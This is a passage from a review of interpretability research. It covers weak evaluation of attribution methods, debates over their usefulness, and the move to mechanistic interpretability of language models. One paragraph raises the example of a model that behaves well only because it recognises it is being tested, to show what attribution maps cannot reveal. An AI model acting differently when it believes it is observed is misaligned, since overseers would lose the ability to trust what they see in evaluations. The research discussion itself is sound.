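The features that made attribution easy to study also made it easy to publish methods without showing that they work. A researcher can adjust a backward rule, choose four photographs whose maps look good, and report a better score on one of several measures that disagree with each other. Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the papers that introduced an explanation method offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. Papers also commonly measured only a single property, often how well the explanation agreed with what people already believed. Still, 58% of the papers included some quantitative evaluation, and the share that relied on anecdotes fell over the period.

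The habit persists in other fields that borrow the methods. *Position* (2026), a review of work on genomic models, found that 86% of studies used only one interpretability method. Most reported one to three cases where the result matched known biology, typically without disclosing whether they had examined others. A method that gave a sensible answer one time in ten could pass such a test if the researchers looked at 30 genes and reported the best three.

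Tests with people are rarer still, though perhaps not as rare as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* suggests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. They identified candidates by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", but not "user study", so they would have missed a paper that described its experiment only as a user study. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of their 312 papers, or about 69 papers from twelve conferences alone, which makes 128 for the entire literature look far too low.

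Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. That is a fair reply, but the quality of the 128 studies is also a concern. Thirteen did not report their number of participants, and many only asked participants whether an explanation was good or compared it with an obviously worse one. Both reviews cover all kinds of explanation, so they don't show that attribution is worse than other kinds. In healthcare, researchers have tested attribution on users more often than any other type.

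Casper raises a more basic objection, that attribution would have limited value even if the maps were accurate, because a map shows only which parts of one input mattered and is little help in predicting how the model will treat unfamiliar inputs. He argues that people could learn the same things by looking at how the model handles a set of test examples. In 2023 he knew of no paper that compared the two approaches, and of only one case in which attribution had taught people something truly new about a model. In that case, scores for individual words helped people write texts that fooled a classifier, though writing them took a great deal of work.

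Research on images provides some evidence against Casper's view. In the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, the control group studied examples and predictions without maps, which is roughly what Casper recommends. They later predicted the model's answers much less accurately than people who had also seen Grad-CAM maps. Maps also revealed the source tag in the horse pictures and the padding around the aeroplanes. Casper's point about unfamiliar inputs is stronger. A map of a horse photograph could not establish what the classifier would do with a tagged Ferrari, so the researchers had to make that picture to find out.

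Geirhos and colleagues seem more favourable to attribution than Casper, since they write that the field has "a relatively good understanding" of how reliable its methods are. The two views are compatible, because knowing how a method fails doesn't make it useful. Researchers know that guided backpropagation's maps barely depend on the class being explained, that integrated gradients depends on its baseline, and that Grad-CAM can highlight an object to which the network assigns a very low probability. This knowledge made attribution more mature, in one sense, than feature visualisation, whose failures were much less well understood. But the knowledge is incomplete, because the standard measures of faithfulness still rank maps differently.

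### The move to the internals of language models

Mechanistic interpretability also began partly with images. Barez and colleagues describe how feature visualisation led in 2020 to a research programme called Circuits, which treated image networks as combinations of understandable features. Similar work on language models began in 2022. By mid-2024, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler features, to models with billions of parameters.

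The survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez and colleagues devotes about one of its 128 pages to input attribution. That reflects the survey's scope, not how many people still work on attribution. No count in these reviews measures the shift directly. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for deciding what to investigate first, for debugging and for initial audits, but consider it insufficient for explaining the internal computation. They give the example of a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. An attribution map could show which words in the prompt affected the answer, but not whether the model had inferred that it was in a test.

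The question that suited image classifiers also fits language models less well. A classifier gives one label, so one map explains it, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can have its own map. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would have at least 200,000 scores, and no single score explains why the whole answer took the form it did. Most methods for finding circuits have the same limitation because they also explain one token at a time.

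Those methods have not yet shown practical value, which attribution also lacks. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. Many features found by sparse autoencoders may play no causal role, and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone can control it.

Attribution has also become a tool in the other branches. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes concept-based methods that use heat maps to locate a concept in a picture or to test whether a prediction depends on it. Researchers who study language models apply the same calculations to internal features instead of pixels to find which ones mattered for an output. They can then check the result by switching those features off, which is much easier than removing an object from a photograph without leaving a hole.
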